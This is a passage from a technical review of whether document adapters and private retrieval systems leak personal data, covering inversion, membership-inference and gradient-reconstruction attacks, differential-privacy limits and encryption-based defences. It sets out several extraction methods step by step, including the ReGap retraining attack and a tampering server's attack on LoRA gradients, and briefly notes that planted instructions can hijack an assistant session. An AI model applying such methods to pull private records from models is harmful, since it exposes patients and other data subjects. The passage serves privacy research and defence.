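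To test privacy, the researchers assumed that an attacker had obtained many documents together with their adapters. They took 30,000 such pairs, held out 100, and used the rest to train a decoder, a T5 language model that writes out a document from its adapter. They measured ROUGE-2 recall, the share of adjacent word pairs in the original that also appear in the reconstruction. Even after more than 10 passes through the training data, recall never exceeded 9%. Most of the outputs were repetitive strings such as "Count of the Count of the". In one of the best reconstructions, shown in the paper, the dates, names and titles are all wrong. A second decoder, built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, wrote fluent text but also missed the key information.

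This is reasonable evidence that a thief who trains an ordinary decoder on 30,000 examples won't get the text back. The researchers draw the stronger conclusion that recovering the documents is extremely difficult, which the experiment doesn't establish. A decoder that mostly repeats one phrase may be a bad decoder. Liu and colleagues point out that a reconstruction score near zero is informative only if the same attack works on an unprotected system. In an experiment they cite on clinical notes, a standard inversion attack scored 0.009 on ROUGE-L against unprotected embeddings.

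The 9% figure is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how the decoder scores when given the adapter of a different document. Any two Wikipedia biographies share word pairs such as "of the" and "born in", so some matches would occur by chance. If the decoder scored 8% with the wrong adapter, it got almost no information from the right one, but if it scored 1%, it got some.

The attack made no use of the generator, except to produce training examples. A generator gives the same adapter whenever it reads the same text, so an attacker who has a copy can check guesses. If T is the generator and a is the stolen adapter, the attacker looks for the text whose adapter comes closest:

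x̂ = arg min ‖T(x) − a‖

Vec2Text attacks embeddings this way, and repeated checking raised its share of exact recoveries from zero to as much as 92%. The attack on DistilledPRAG did not revise its first guess. Only an experiment could show whether adapters are harder to search than embeddings. They may be, because a small change to the text might change the adapter in ways that give the attacker little guidance.

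An attacker who already knows most of a document has an easier task. Suppose the psychiatric clinic sends every patient the same form letter, and the attacker knows everything in one patient's letter except the diagnosis. They can make an adapter for each of 1,000 possible diagnoses and check which one matches the stolen adapter. DistilledPRAG makes this somewhat harder by combining three retrieved documents into one adapter, so the attacker would have to know or guess the other two as well.

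The simplest attack is to load the adapter and ask about the document, since the adapter is made to answer such questions. The T5 decoder got the names and dates wrong, but the adapted model might get them right when asked. The benchmark scores don't measure how often it would, because the questions were about Wikipedia and Llama had learned some of the answers in its original training. The model could still answer some questions when the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones.

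### Adapters trained to reproduce their documents

Devine and colleagues trained their hypernetwork, the Internalizer, to turn a document into an adapter that lets a frozen model reproduce the document word for word. DistilledPRAG's developers hoped to prevent this kind of recovery. The model's instruction is always "Reproduce the document," so everything specific to the document has to come from the adapter.

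Two design choices help the system retain detail. First, it cuts each document into chunks of at most 512 tokens, gives each chunk its own rank-16 block, and adds one shared block for corrections that every document needs. A 512-token document therefore gets an adapter of rank 32, and a 4,096-token document gets one of rank 144. Second, training gives extra weight to tokens that the adapted model still predicts wrongly. Devine and colleagues added this weighting because the hardest tokens to store are often names and numbers, which later tasks are likely to need. Names and numbers are also the details a patient would most want to keep private.

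The researchers tested the adapters on 232 documents that the hypernetwork had not seen in training, using a model with 284 billion parameters. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's first choice for the next token was right 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without it. The correct token was among its top five choices 97.8% of the time with the adapter, compared with 83.5% without it. The table shows how the accuracy of its first choice varied with document length, for text taken from PDF files.

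| Document length in tokens | Adapter rank | Correct with the adapter | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 86.2% | 59.1% |
| 2,048 | 80 | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| 4,096 | 144 | 80.2% | 61.7% |
| 8,192 | 272 | 67.6% | 64.5% |
| 16,384 | 528 | 24.6% | 65.4% |

Perplexity gives a better idea of how much of the text the adapter contains. A model with perplexity P needs an average of log₂ P bits to encode each token. For 512-token documents, perplexity was 6.89 without the adapter and 1.55 with it, so the totals are

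512 × log₂ 6.89 ≈ 1,430 bits without the adapter

512 × log₂ 1.55 ≈ 320 bits with the adapter

The adapter therefore supplied about 1,100 of the 1,430 bits, or 77% of what the model could not predict without it. By this measure, the parameters retained most of the wording.

The model received the true preceding text before each prediction, as in the work of Kuratov and colleagues, so its 86.2% accuracy doesn't mean a thief could print out the document. At that accuracy, a model generating text without that help would make a mistake about once every seven tokens and then continue from it.

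Short stretches are easier to recover. If errors were independent, the chance of getting 20 tokens in a row right would be 0.862²⁰, or about 5%, compared with roughly 1 in 37,000 without the adapter. Real errors tend to cluster around difficult words, so long correct stretches are probably more common than this. A thief could also keep several candidates at each step instead of only the first choice. The true token was among the top five 98.7% of the time at this length, which leaves far fewer texts to search.

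Some attackers would already have the preceding text. Someone who knows the clinic's form letter could enter it up to "The patient started" and see which drug the adapted model gives the highest probability. The researchers' test closely resembles this attack, but they did not report accuracy separately for names, numbers or diagnoses.

The adapters stopped working beyond the lengths used in training. At 8,192 tokens, they improved accuracy by only 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the type of document, and at 16,384 tokens they made predictions much worse. The hypernetwork had never produced adapters from more than eight chunks. This limit gives long documents little protection, because an operator could split a longer file into parts and make a separate adapter for each.

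Devine and colleagues describe the Internalizer as a starting point for further training. They have not yet tested whether its adapters help a model answer questions. They next plan to train it on real tasks, so that it favors the facts, names and figures a task needs over everything else. That might reduce verbatim recitation, but the sensitive facts would be among the last details the adapters lost.

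### Questioning the adapted model

Mansuri and colleagues used the public version of Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork that learns to imitate answers, to test what a model could output about a document with only the adapter loaded. They were building a search tool for scientific papers, not trying to attack Doc-to-LoRA, so their results show what ordinary questions can recover.

One demonstration used an adapter made from a recipe for cacio e pepe, a Roman pasta dish. The model correctly named the cheese as Pecorino Romano and, when asked to write out the recipe, reproduced it faithfully with minor paraphrases. When this adapter was averaged with one made from a recipe for a Japanese noodle soup, the model invented a dish with Parmesan and cream, which were in neither recipe. These were single examples, but they suggest that blending memories may produce false details instead of hiding the true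 ones, and a false diagnosis could harm a patient as much as a leaked one.

In a larger test, the researchers made adapters from 500 physics abstracts, had the model write about each one, and compared the output with the true abstract and 99 others from the same subfield. The true abstract was the closest match 91.8% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. A simpler method, which inserted an average of the model's hidden states into a prompt, succeeded 6.0% of the time.

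If the method works as well on letters as on abstracts, someone who stole an adapter from the clinic and had 100 letters that it might have come from could probably identify the right one. The match would show that the clinic had stored that patient's letter, even if the model never repeated a sentence of it.

Mansuri and colleagues report a "verbatim copy rate" of 56% for Doc-to-LoRA. This rate counts words that appear anywhere in the source papers, in any order, so it does not measure extraction. Two randomly chosen abstracts share about 30% of their words. The rate also excludes numbers, so a leaked dose or account number would not affect it.

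Scaling down the stored vectors made the model's descriptions less specific. As the researchers shrank the vectors made from an encyclopedia article, the model's label for the article changed from "Citric acid cycle metabolism" to "Cellular respiration". An operator who shrank a letter's vectors to store only its general subject might still leak the details, because shrinking keeps the vectors' direction. A thief could scale them up again, trying a few sizes until the details returned.

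### Why the results differ

| System | What training rewards | Rank | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilledPRAG | Correct answers, and imitating a model that can read the text | 2 | Trained decoders to write the text from the adapter | At most 9% of adjacent word pairs |
| Internalizer | Reproducing the text | 32–144 | Tested next-token predictions, supplying the true preceding text | 84.9% of tokens, against 63.4% without the adapter |
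| Doc-to-LoRA | Imitating the answers of a model that can read the text | 8 | Had the adapted model write about its document | Right document singled out from 100 in 91.8% of cases |

The training objective probably explains much of the difference in how much of a document's wording survives. The Internalizer loses accuracy for every token it fails to store. A hypernetwork trained on questions can drop a sentence that no question depends on, and it can keep a fact without its original wording. DistilledPRAG's poor reconstructions and Doc-to-LoRA's good descriptions are both what one would expect from this training.

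The difference in rank matters less than it appears to in the table. The Internalizer's adapters have at least 16 times the rank of DistilledPRAG's, and a larger adapter can store more. But even a rank-2 correction to one large matrix in each layer of Llama 3 8B would contain more than a million numbers. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to explain why the decoder could not recover a single date.

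The results are hard to compare mainly because the studies used different attacks. The T5 decoder had to learn from scratch how to interpret an adapter, while the other two studies loaded each adapter into the model it was made for, which can already use it. DistilledPRAG's second decoder, a Llama model, did no better than the T5 decoder, but it also had to reproduce a whole document instead of answering a question about one. If the researchers had asked the adapted model for the missing names and dates, the same adapters might have looked much less private. Conversely, a trained decoder might fail on the Internalizer's adapters even though they contain most of the text.

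### Tracing what an adapter was trained on

Many adapters are trained by ordinary gradient descent instead of being generated by a hypernetwork. Researchers have studied leakage from these for longer, mostly using adapters trained on large collections of texts. Some concluded that such adapters were safe from membership inference because training changes so few of the model's parameters. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, argue that those tests overlooked how access to the original model helps an attacker. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, and that model is often public.

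The attacker can therefore measure how well the model predicts a suspected text with and without the adapter. In its simplest form, the score is

score(x) = loss of the original model on x − loss of the adapted model on x

where loss is the average prediction error. A simple text has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, so low loss alone is a poor sign of membership. A large drop in loss when the adapter is loaded is a better one.

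Ran and colleagues tested 15 attacks on adapters trained with settings chosen to avoid overfitting. With Llama 2, the highest AUCs were 0.765 on news articles, 0.721 on chat conversations and 0.775 on medical exam questions. An AUC of 0.775 means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack scores the training text higher 77.5% of the time. Comparing the adapted model with the original consistently strengthened the attacks. These averages don't show how many people an attacker could identify with few false accusations. Of four defences, two reduced leakage while keeping the model useful: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers untrained.

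An adapter made from a single document is probably easier to trace to its source, because it is trained on one text rather than thousands. The Internalizer's results fit this expectation, because the adapter made from a document sharply cuts the document's perplexity, and an adapter made from an unrelated letter would probably not cut it as much.

Extracting a document's text is harder than confirming that the document was in the training data. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters were highly resistant to extraction, even under a loose definition of memorization. The paper builds on an attack that gives the model a single beginning-of-text token, lets it write freely, and checks the output for passages from the training data. The attacker sees only the output and doesn't target any particular record. Someone who steals an adapter made from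 one patient's letter can do better, because they know roughly what kind of document it contains and can tailor their prompts to it.

Those adapters may also have resisted extraction because they were trained briefly on a large collection, so each record appeared only a few times. Tan and colleagues found that adapters store much more of a secret when it is repeated, and training on a single document repeats its main facts.

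### When direct questions fail

A secret that a model doesn't give up when asked may still be recoverable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained language models on pairs of people and email addresses from the Enron collection, then trained them further on unrelated Wikipedia text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. Their attack, ReGap, tried to bring the addresses back without using any real ones:

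1. The attacker has the model generate several possible addresses for each of a list of names.
2. The attacker keeps the addresses to which the model assigns the highest probability.
3. The attacker trains a new adapter on those names and addresses, right or wrong.
4. The attacker loads the adapter and asks for the target addresses again.

Across six models, this increased the share of target addresses recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points. It still helped when the names used for training differed from the target names and none of the generated addresses was a correct answer.

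The researchers then checked whether the adapters had merely taught the model to guess addresses in the right format. They loaded the same adapters into two versions of a model, one that had seen the target addresses and one that had not. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the first and did not rise in the second. The attack worked much less well when names and addresses were paired at random, and after the researchers applied a method designed to make the model unlearn the addresses. The attack is therefore a greater threat to details that follow a pattern than to random codes.

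These secrets were in the models themselves, not in adapters made from documents, so the percentages don't apply to parameter memory, but the method of attack might. A thief who has both an adapter and its model can continue training them, which a user of a chat window can't do. If a tester asks the adapted model for a diagnosis and gets no answer, that therefore rules out only the simplest attack.

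### Text recovered from training updates

Some of the most complete recoveries of text from adapters come from federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organization computes how the adapter should change to fit its own texts and sends this gradient to a central server. The attacker, usually the server, sees a gradient computed from a few known steps on a small batch of texts, whereas a thief who copies a memory bank sees only a finished adapter.

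Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, designed an attack called UTR for a server that follows the rules and only observes. It exploits a simple relationship in the adapter's first layer. If one word's vector v activates a neuron, with gradients ∇w for the neuron's weights and ∇b for its bias, then

∇w / ∇b = v

The server can then look up v in the model's public vocabulary table. When several words activate the same neuron, the ratio mixes their vectors, so the attack gathers the ratios from many neurons and tests which words in the vocabulary could have produced them. It then arranges the matching words into sentences, discards the ungrammatical ones, and checks each remaining sentence against the gradients of a later adapter.

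UTR recovered batches of up to 8 short sentences almost perfectly from all three models tested. It also recovered batches of 128 with Qwen2.5-7B, but with GPT-2 Large it failed completely on film reviews once the batch reached 64. The number of different words it can recover depends on the adapter's width, and the main tests used wide adapters, half as wide as the model's hidden state. The attack does not directly apply to LoRA, which has a different design from these adapters. Adding noise to the gradients cut recovery below 2%, but that much noise made the trained model unusable.

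*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) attacks LoRA itself, using a server that tampers with the model before sending it out. The server changes the codes that mark each token's position, then sets the adapter's starting values so that the gradient for each column of the matrix B contains mainly the token at one chosen position. A rank-4 adapter can expose only four tokens per matrix this way, so the server targets different positions in each layer. Four layers are enough to expose a 16-token text.

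An attack in which the server tampers with the model recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from three of the four models tested. With 64 texts in a batch, it recovered between 42% and 52% of the tokens, and it did worse on longer texts. The tampering ruins the model for its real task, which a participant might notice, but the server needs only one round of training to get the data. Sami and colleagues showed that a low rank alone does not protect the text, since rank-2 adapters over several layers leaked as much as a rank-16 adapter in one layer.

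Neither result shows that anyone could recover a letter from a stored adapter. A hypernetwork such as Doc-to-LoRA computes no gradient when it stores a new document, so these attacks have nothing to intercept. An attack on gradients might work on an adapter trained separately on each document if training took a single step of plain gradient descent from a known starting point, because the change in the adapter is then a rescaled gradient. Each further step mixes in another gradient, which makes the individual words harder to separate. A hospital that shares adapters should therefore avoid sending out intermediate versions saved during training.

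### What a convincing test would need

None of these studies compared leakage between storage forms at equal accuracy. The DistilledPRAG paper reports how well its adapters answered questions, but not how many private facts an attacker could get by asking. Devine and colleagues measured how much text their adapters stored and did not test them on question answering. Without both measurements, a system that leaks less may do so only because it is less useful.

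Tests should assume that the attacker has a copy of the encoder or hypernetwork, as an employee or a customer of an open system would. The attacker could then make unlimited practice adapters, check guesses against the stolen adapter, query the adapted model and train it further. Liu and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed used attacks that did not adapt to the defence. In 38% of the papers that measured copied text, adaptive attackers recovered protected information.

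The secrets should be things that people want to hide, such as diagnoses, debts and home addresses, and the test should count a fact as leaked even if the wording changes. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a filter on a RAG system's answers stopped it from copying any run of 20 tokens, but an attacker who adapted three queries to the system's replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The facts should also be invented, so that the model cannot know them already. A second set of adapters, made from the same letters with different diagnoses, would show how often the attacker succeeds by guessing. Li and colleagues controlled for guessing with a matched model that had never seen the secrets.

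A test also needs enough documents to support a claim of safety. Suppose an attacker tries to recover the diagnosis from 100 adapters and fails every time. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 100 failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3%. The true rate could therefore still be nearly 3%, which would expose about 300 patients in a clinic with 10,000 letters. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 adapters with no successes. The adapters would have to be trained on different documents, because 3,000 failed questions about one letter show only that that letter is hard to extract.

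## What privacy guarantees can compression give?

Compression alone gives no privacy guarantee for the facts that a memory is meant to recall. If a patient's assistant can use an adapter to name the patient's drug correctly 90% of the time, a thief who loads the same adapter and asks the same question will get the right answer equally often, because the adapter's parameters are the same whoever loads them.

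Compression can therefore hide only what no permitted question needs. An operator could store the words "avoid ibuprofen" in place of the psychiatric clinic's letter. That would answer the patient's question about painkillers and leave a thief unsure which drug the patient takes, because doctors give the same warning with many medicines. But the assistant could no longer tell a new doctor what the patient takes. An attacker could also combine answers, and one who learned that the patient avoids ibuprofen, has regular blood tests and sees a psychiatrist would probably guess lithium.

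### Differential privacy and what counts as a record

Differential privacy puts a number on this conflict. A randomized method M that turns data into an output is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. The output could be an answer, an adapter or a collection of artificial records. At ε = 0, the record has no effect on the output. At ε = 1, it can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10, about 22,000 times. Many systems use a looser version that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows for rare failures.

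The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows. Further computation on the output can't weaken it unless that computation reads the original data again. Releasing more outputs from the same data does weaken it, because their values of ε add up.

The protection a given ε provides depends heavily on what counts as a record. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) compares five private RAG systems, all of which protect single documents. If a patient has twenty letters in the store, an ε of 10 per document guarantees only an ε of 200 for the patient. In training, a record can be smaller than a document. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) protects sequences of 512 tokens, so the clinic's 1,200-token letter would count as three records.

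A hypernetwork trained with differential privacy could be misunderstood in a similar way. The training would limit what the hypernetwork's own parameters reveal about its training documents, but not what an adapter reveals about the letter it encodes, because the letter is not part of the training data. If the hypernetwork always produces the same adapter from the same text, and different adapters from different letters, no finite ε describes the adapter's privacy.

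### The limit for one document

Suppose the whole letter counts as one record, and a system makes an ε-differentially private adapter from that letter alone. The letter contains a secret with n equally likely values, such as a PIN. An attacker who knows the rest of the letter examines the adapter and makes one guess at the secret.

Let p_v be the probability that the attacker guesses v when the secret really is v, and let p be the average of these over all n values. Changing the secret changes only one record, so the attacker must also guess v with a probability of at least e^(−ε) p_v when the secret is something else. For any given secret, the probabilities of the different guesses can't add up to more than 1. Adding them up over all n possible secrets gives

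n ≥ Σ [p_v + (n − 1) e^(−ε) p_v] = n p [1 + (n − 1) e^(−ε)]

and therefore

p ≤ e^ε / (n − 1 + e^ε)

For a four-digit PIN, n is 10,000. With ε = 1, the attacker is right at most 0.03% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a blind guess. Being right 90% of the time requires e^ε to be at least 9 × 9,999, so ε must be at least 11.4.

The same limit applies to the patient's assistant, because it has to get the PIN from the same adapter. An adapter made from one document therefore can't both recall a fact reliably and protect it strongly. The derivation doesn't depend on any property of neural networks, so it also applies to soft tokens, embeddings and summaries.

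| Secret | Blind guess | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 5 | Limit at ε = 10 | ε needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% | 2.2 |
| One diagnosis out of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% | 9.1 |
| Four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% | 11.4 |
| One name out of a million | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 16.0 |

These figures assume that D and D′ differ by swapping one letter for another. Some systems instead protect against adding or removing a letter. The limit is then e^ε/n, and recalling the PIN 90% of the time needs an ε of at least 9.1. Real secrets are also not equally likely. For example, a psychiatric clinic treats some conditions far more often than others. An attacker who can already guess a patient's diagnosis well can use the adapter to guess it better, but the adapter can multiply the odds of one diagnosis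 against another by at most e^ε.

Many studies of private RAG use an ε of about 10, which would allow an attacker to pick the correct diagnosis out of 1,000 possibilities almost every time. Zhang found that none of the papers justified this value using real deployments, and concluded that it reflects where the methods become useful.

### Facts that many documents share

Differential privacy works much better when many people's documents support the same answer. In noisy voting, a common method for private RAG, the system splits the retrieved documents at random into separate groups. The language model reads each group and votes for the next word of the answer. The system then picks a word at random, choosing each word w with a probability proportional to

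exp(ε × votes(w) / 2)

Each letter belongs to one group, so it can change only one vote. Suppose ε is 1 and the next word could be any of 1,000 drug names. If 30 groups all vote for lithium, it is about 3.3 million times as likely as each alternative, and the system almost always chooses it. If the store contains only one letter, lithium gets one vote, which makes it 1.65 times as likely as each alternative, and the system chooses it 0.16% of the time. A hospital could use this method to report that its bipolar patients often take lithium without revealing whether a particular patient does.

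Every word chosen this way uses some of the privacy budget, so systems try to vote less often. Zhang describes two approaches. DPSparseVoteRAG uses privacy budget only when the word chosen with the documents differs from the one the model would have written without them. DP-KSA privately selects keywords that recur across answers based on different documents, then writes the final answer from those keywords alone. DPSparseVoteRAG mostly needed an ε of at least 10 per answer to outperform a model with no documents, while DP-KSA needed about 2.

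If each answer has an ε of 10, 100 answers can have a total ε of 1,000. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each document its own privacy budget. Its system, MURAG, draws on a document's budget only when the document's relevance to a question passes a threshold, and stops using the document once its budget runs out. MURAG answered 100 questions with a total ε of 10 and usually did better than the model alone. Making each answer private separately and adding up the ε values required a total of over 1,000 for similar accuracy.

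The test questions favored MURAG. On the standard benchmarks, most documents were relevant to only one or two of the 100 questions, and in the main tests each document could contribute to only one answer. A personal memory, however, gets repeated questions about the same documents. A patient who asked about lithium twice might find the letter unavailable the second time. By Zhang's calculation, if each question has a 25% chance of using a particular document, that document has a 50% chance of becoming unavailable in fewer than three questions. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as documents, which causes no further privacy loss but doesn't help with new questions about the same letter.

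*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) further eases the trade-off between privacy and accuracy with SparsePay-RAG, a system that sorts documents by public topics and searches only the relevant ones. The model uses the documents only for words it can't predict confidently without them. The system then caps and averages the changes that the documents make to the model's predictions, so it only has to protect those changes. The table shows the share of 100 general-knowledge questions that two models answered correctly with Wikipedia as the document store.

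| Method | OPT-1.3B, ε = 1 | OPT-1.3B, ε = 10 | Llama 3.1 8B, ε = 1 | Llama 3.1 8B, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 31% | 31% | 79% | 79% |
| MURAG | 17% | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| SparsePay-RAG | 40% | 51% | 83% | 85% |
| Ordinary RAG, no privacy | 60% | 60% | 85% | 85% |

With SparsePay-RAG at ε = 1, the larger model answered only four more questions correctly than it did with no documents. It could already answer most of the questions without them, and Wikipedia repeats many facts in several articles. A model can't answer questions about one patient's prescription without that patient's documents, and the prescription isn't repeated across several of them, so we can infer little from these results about a personal assistant.

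Both teams also tested a membership attack that asks 30 questions about each document. On medical conversations, SparsePay-RAG at ε = 1 reduced the attack's AUC from 0.717 to 0.503, close to random guessing. MURAG at ε = 10 reduced it from about 0.6 to about 0.5, an encouraging result that the privacy guarantee doesn't ensure. Zhang shows that differential privacy limits the AUC to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.99995 at ε = 10, so a better attack on MURAG could still succeed.

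### What private RAG leaves exposed

These guarantees cover only the text of the answers. MURAG and SparsePay-RAG both keep the original documents, so someone who steals the store gets all of them. Sun and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't cover response times, which may depend on the documents retrieved. The artificial records of Mori and colleagues give better protection because their system adds the randomness before anyone asks a question. Their guarantee therefore holds for any number of questions, and also if someone steals only the artificial records.

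Showing users the source documents breaks the guarantee. A system can't display a letter that isn't in its store, so the definition allows it to display a stored letter with probability at most δ. Many office assistants link to their sources, so they can't offer this guarantee for the linked documents.

For the same reason, making only the search random doesn't guarantee privacy. Arzanipour and colleagues propose adding noise to the relevance scores and argue that the language model can't then increase the leakage. But it can, because it also reads the text of the chosen documents. If it copies an identifiable letter into its answer, the reader knows that the letter was in the store, however random the search was.

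### Private training of adapters

Developers can train an adapter privately with a method called DP-SGD. Each record i produces a gradient gᵢ, which indicates how the adapter should change to fit that record. The system shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds up the gradients from a batch of b records, and adds random noise:

(1/b) × [Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise]

Suppose C is 1, so a single letter can push the adapter by at most 1. *LoRA and Privacy* (Hu, Düngler and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard formula for the noise needed. For one training step with ε just below 1 and δ at 0.00001, the noise must have a standard deviation of about 6.9 in every direction, which hides a single letter's push. But if 1,000 patients' letters push the adapter the same way, their combined push can reach 1,000, far above the noise. Further training steps would need more noise to keep the same total ε.

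Ramesh and colleagues measured how differentially private training affects what an adapter learns. They trained adapters for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen. The model then wrote articles from their titles, and a second model checked each claim against the original article. On AI topics newer than GPT-J's original training, 37.7% of claims were correct with ordinary adapter training, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Without adapter training, 32.9% were correct, so training at ε = 8 had no measurable benefit on these topics.

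A fact had to appear several times in the training data before a privately trained model learned it. Under stricter privacy settings, the model did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested. The model also made false statements instead of leaving out what it hadn't learned, which would be dangerous in a medical assistant. Perplexity was a poor indicator of accuracy, because the privately trained models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one despite being less accurate.

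*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi et al., 2026) tests how well private training resists membership inference. The table shows average AUCs for a 1-billion-parameter model adapted to text similar to its original training data.

| What the developer trains | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
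| Prefix | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Whole model | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Private training reduced leakage in every case, but at ε = 8 the prefixes still leaked heavily. They leaked much less, with an AUC of 0.63, when the text was unlike the model's original training data. A clinic can't easily tell whether its letters resemble that data, because most developers don't disclose what their models were trained on.

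Some of the results at ε = 0.1 are higher than the leakage permitted by the guarantee can explain. By Zhang's formula, the AUC should be at most about 0.525, but it was 0.75 for the whole model. The training texts may have differed from the comparison texts in some other way, which would let an attack tell them apart without any leakage. Chance or an error in the private training could also explain the result.

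### Is low-rank training private without added noise?

Some researchers have argued that adapters inherently protect privacy. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) compares low-rank adaptation to DP-SGD because both reduce how much one record can change the model. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2024) prove a formal version of this comparison in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*.

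They consider an adapter BA in which A keeps its random starting values and training changes only B. If G is the sum of the gradients for the full weight matrix, the adapter changes the weights in proportion to

G AᵀA = G + G(AᵀA − I)

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is what ordinary training would do. The second is random because A is random, and it behaves like noise with a variance proportional to 1/r, where r is the rank. A lower rank therefore means more noise.

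In their experiments with GPT-2, training this kind of adapter instead of the whole model lowered the AUC of a membership attack on medical papers from 0.929 to 0.546. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the AUC fell only from 0.963 to 0.952. The adapters also predicted new text less accurately, so some of the apparent protection may come from learning less.

The proof requires that A stay fixed, that only the final model be released, and that the gradients change the weights substantially in every direction. Without added noise, the last condition is

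Γ = ηβbλ / (4C²T[(1 + ηβ)^T − 1]) > 1

Here b is the batch size, T is the number of training steps, C is the maximum length of a gradient, η is the learning rate, β measures the smoothness of the loss, and λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of GGᵀ. This condition is much stricter than it looks. For a weight matrix with n rows, λ can't exceed T²C²/n, because G is the sum of T gradients of length at most C. The expression in square brackets is at least Tηβ. Substituting both gives

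Γ ≤ b / (4n)

The proof therefore applies only to batches of more than 4n records. The matrices in the GPT-2 experiments had 768 rows, which would require batches of more than 3,072 texts, but the experiments used batches of 8 and 16. If each record is a whole document, an adapter trained on one document has a batch of one, so the proof can't apply to it.

Hu and colleagues prove that, without added noise, this kind of training is not differentially private for any ε, because the same random matrix, AᵀA, multiplies every row of G. An attacker who knows some of the rows can learn about the matrix and use it to work out the others. This is often even easier for someone who steals an adapter file, because the file normally contains A itself. The proof also covers the first training step of a standard LoRA adapter.

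To test the result, Hu and colleagues attacked image classifiers in 2,000 trials. The attacker knew every training record except one and could choose what that record was. The attack's AUC exceeded 0.99 at every rank from 16 to 512. Few real attackers would know this much, but someone with the clinic's form letter and a list of possible diagnoses would be in a similar position.

Low rank makes some weaker attacks harder. *JUMP* (2026), which studied a type of language model that fills in text in parallel, reports attack AUCs of 0.512 to 0.675 for adapters of increasing size and 0.938 for training the whole model. But in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025), planted canaries reached the highest exposure the test could measure under LoRA without added noise. The effect of low rank varies too much for an operator to treat it as a guarantee.

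Low rank can strengthen the guarantee once a system adds noise. A random rank-8 adapter in a space of 2,304 dimensions captures about 0.3% of a record's squared effect on average, so the same noise hides the record better. Standard privacy calculations ignore this benefit, and *DP-SAPF* (2026) proves that they give the same ε for low-rank and full training when the clipping and noise are the same. Hu and colleagues calculated the benefit directly and achieved better accuracy than DP-SGD on an image task at small values of ε, but the advantage disappeared at larger values. None of these results covers adapters from a hypernetwork such as Doc-to-LoRA, which computes the whole adapter from the document instead of training it from a random matrix A.

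### Controlling who can read the memory

Encryption, trusted hardware and on-device storage restrict who can read a memory but leave its contents unchanged, so they don't make the assistant less accurate. They work equally well for text and adapters.

A thief who copies an encrypted memory bank without the secret key learns little beyond the size of the files. Size can still reveal something about a document, because some adapters grow with its length. Standard encryption is safer than a special-purpose scheme such as KV-Cloak, which researchers have broken. But the system has to decrypt a memory before an ordinary model can use it, so encryption doesn't protect it from someone who controls the server while it is answering. Computing on data that stays encrypted is possible, but much slower.

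Trusted hardware addresses this weakness by running the model in a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read. The processor can also prove to the patient's device which program it is running, and the device sends the key only if it recognizes the program. The patient still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program. The protection fails if private data leaves the protected area unencrypted, which Luo and colleagues warn can happen with large attention caches.

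If the patient's own device stores the memory and runs the model, neither the provider nor a thief who breaks into its servers can read the memory there. Someone who takes over the device can still read everything. The device also has to be powerful enough to run a good model.

| Protection | Outsider who asks questions | Thief who copies the provider's store | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks | Stops anyone without access to the document | No protection | No protection |
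| Encrypted storage | No protection | Stops a thief who lacks the key | No protection while the system is answering |
| Trusted hardware with encrypted storage | No protection | Stops a thief who lacks the key | Stops it if the hardware and program are sound |
| Memory and model on the user's device | Stops anyone who can't use the device | Leaves nothing to steal | Stops it |
| Private RAG | Limits what answers reveal about each record | No protection | No protection |
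| Artificial records or adapters made from many documents with differential privacy | Limits what they reveal about each record | The same limit, if the operator has deleted the originals | No protection if it received the originals |
| Adapter made from one document without noise | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A hospital could combine these protections by using differential privacy for a shared assistant that draws on thousands of patients' records, and encrypting each patient's own letters with a key that only the patient's device releases. The shared assistant would miss rare facts, but the patient's own assistant could look up the exact prescription.

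Planted instructions would remain a threat, because a hijacked session can still decrypt the letter. Enough noise to hide the prescription from the attacker would also hide it from the patient, so the defence has to restrict where the assistant can send what it reads.

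## Can a compressed document be deleted, and is it still personal data?

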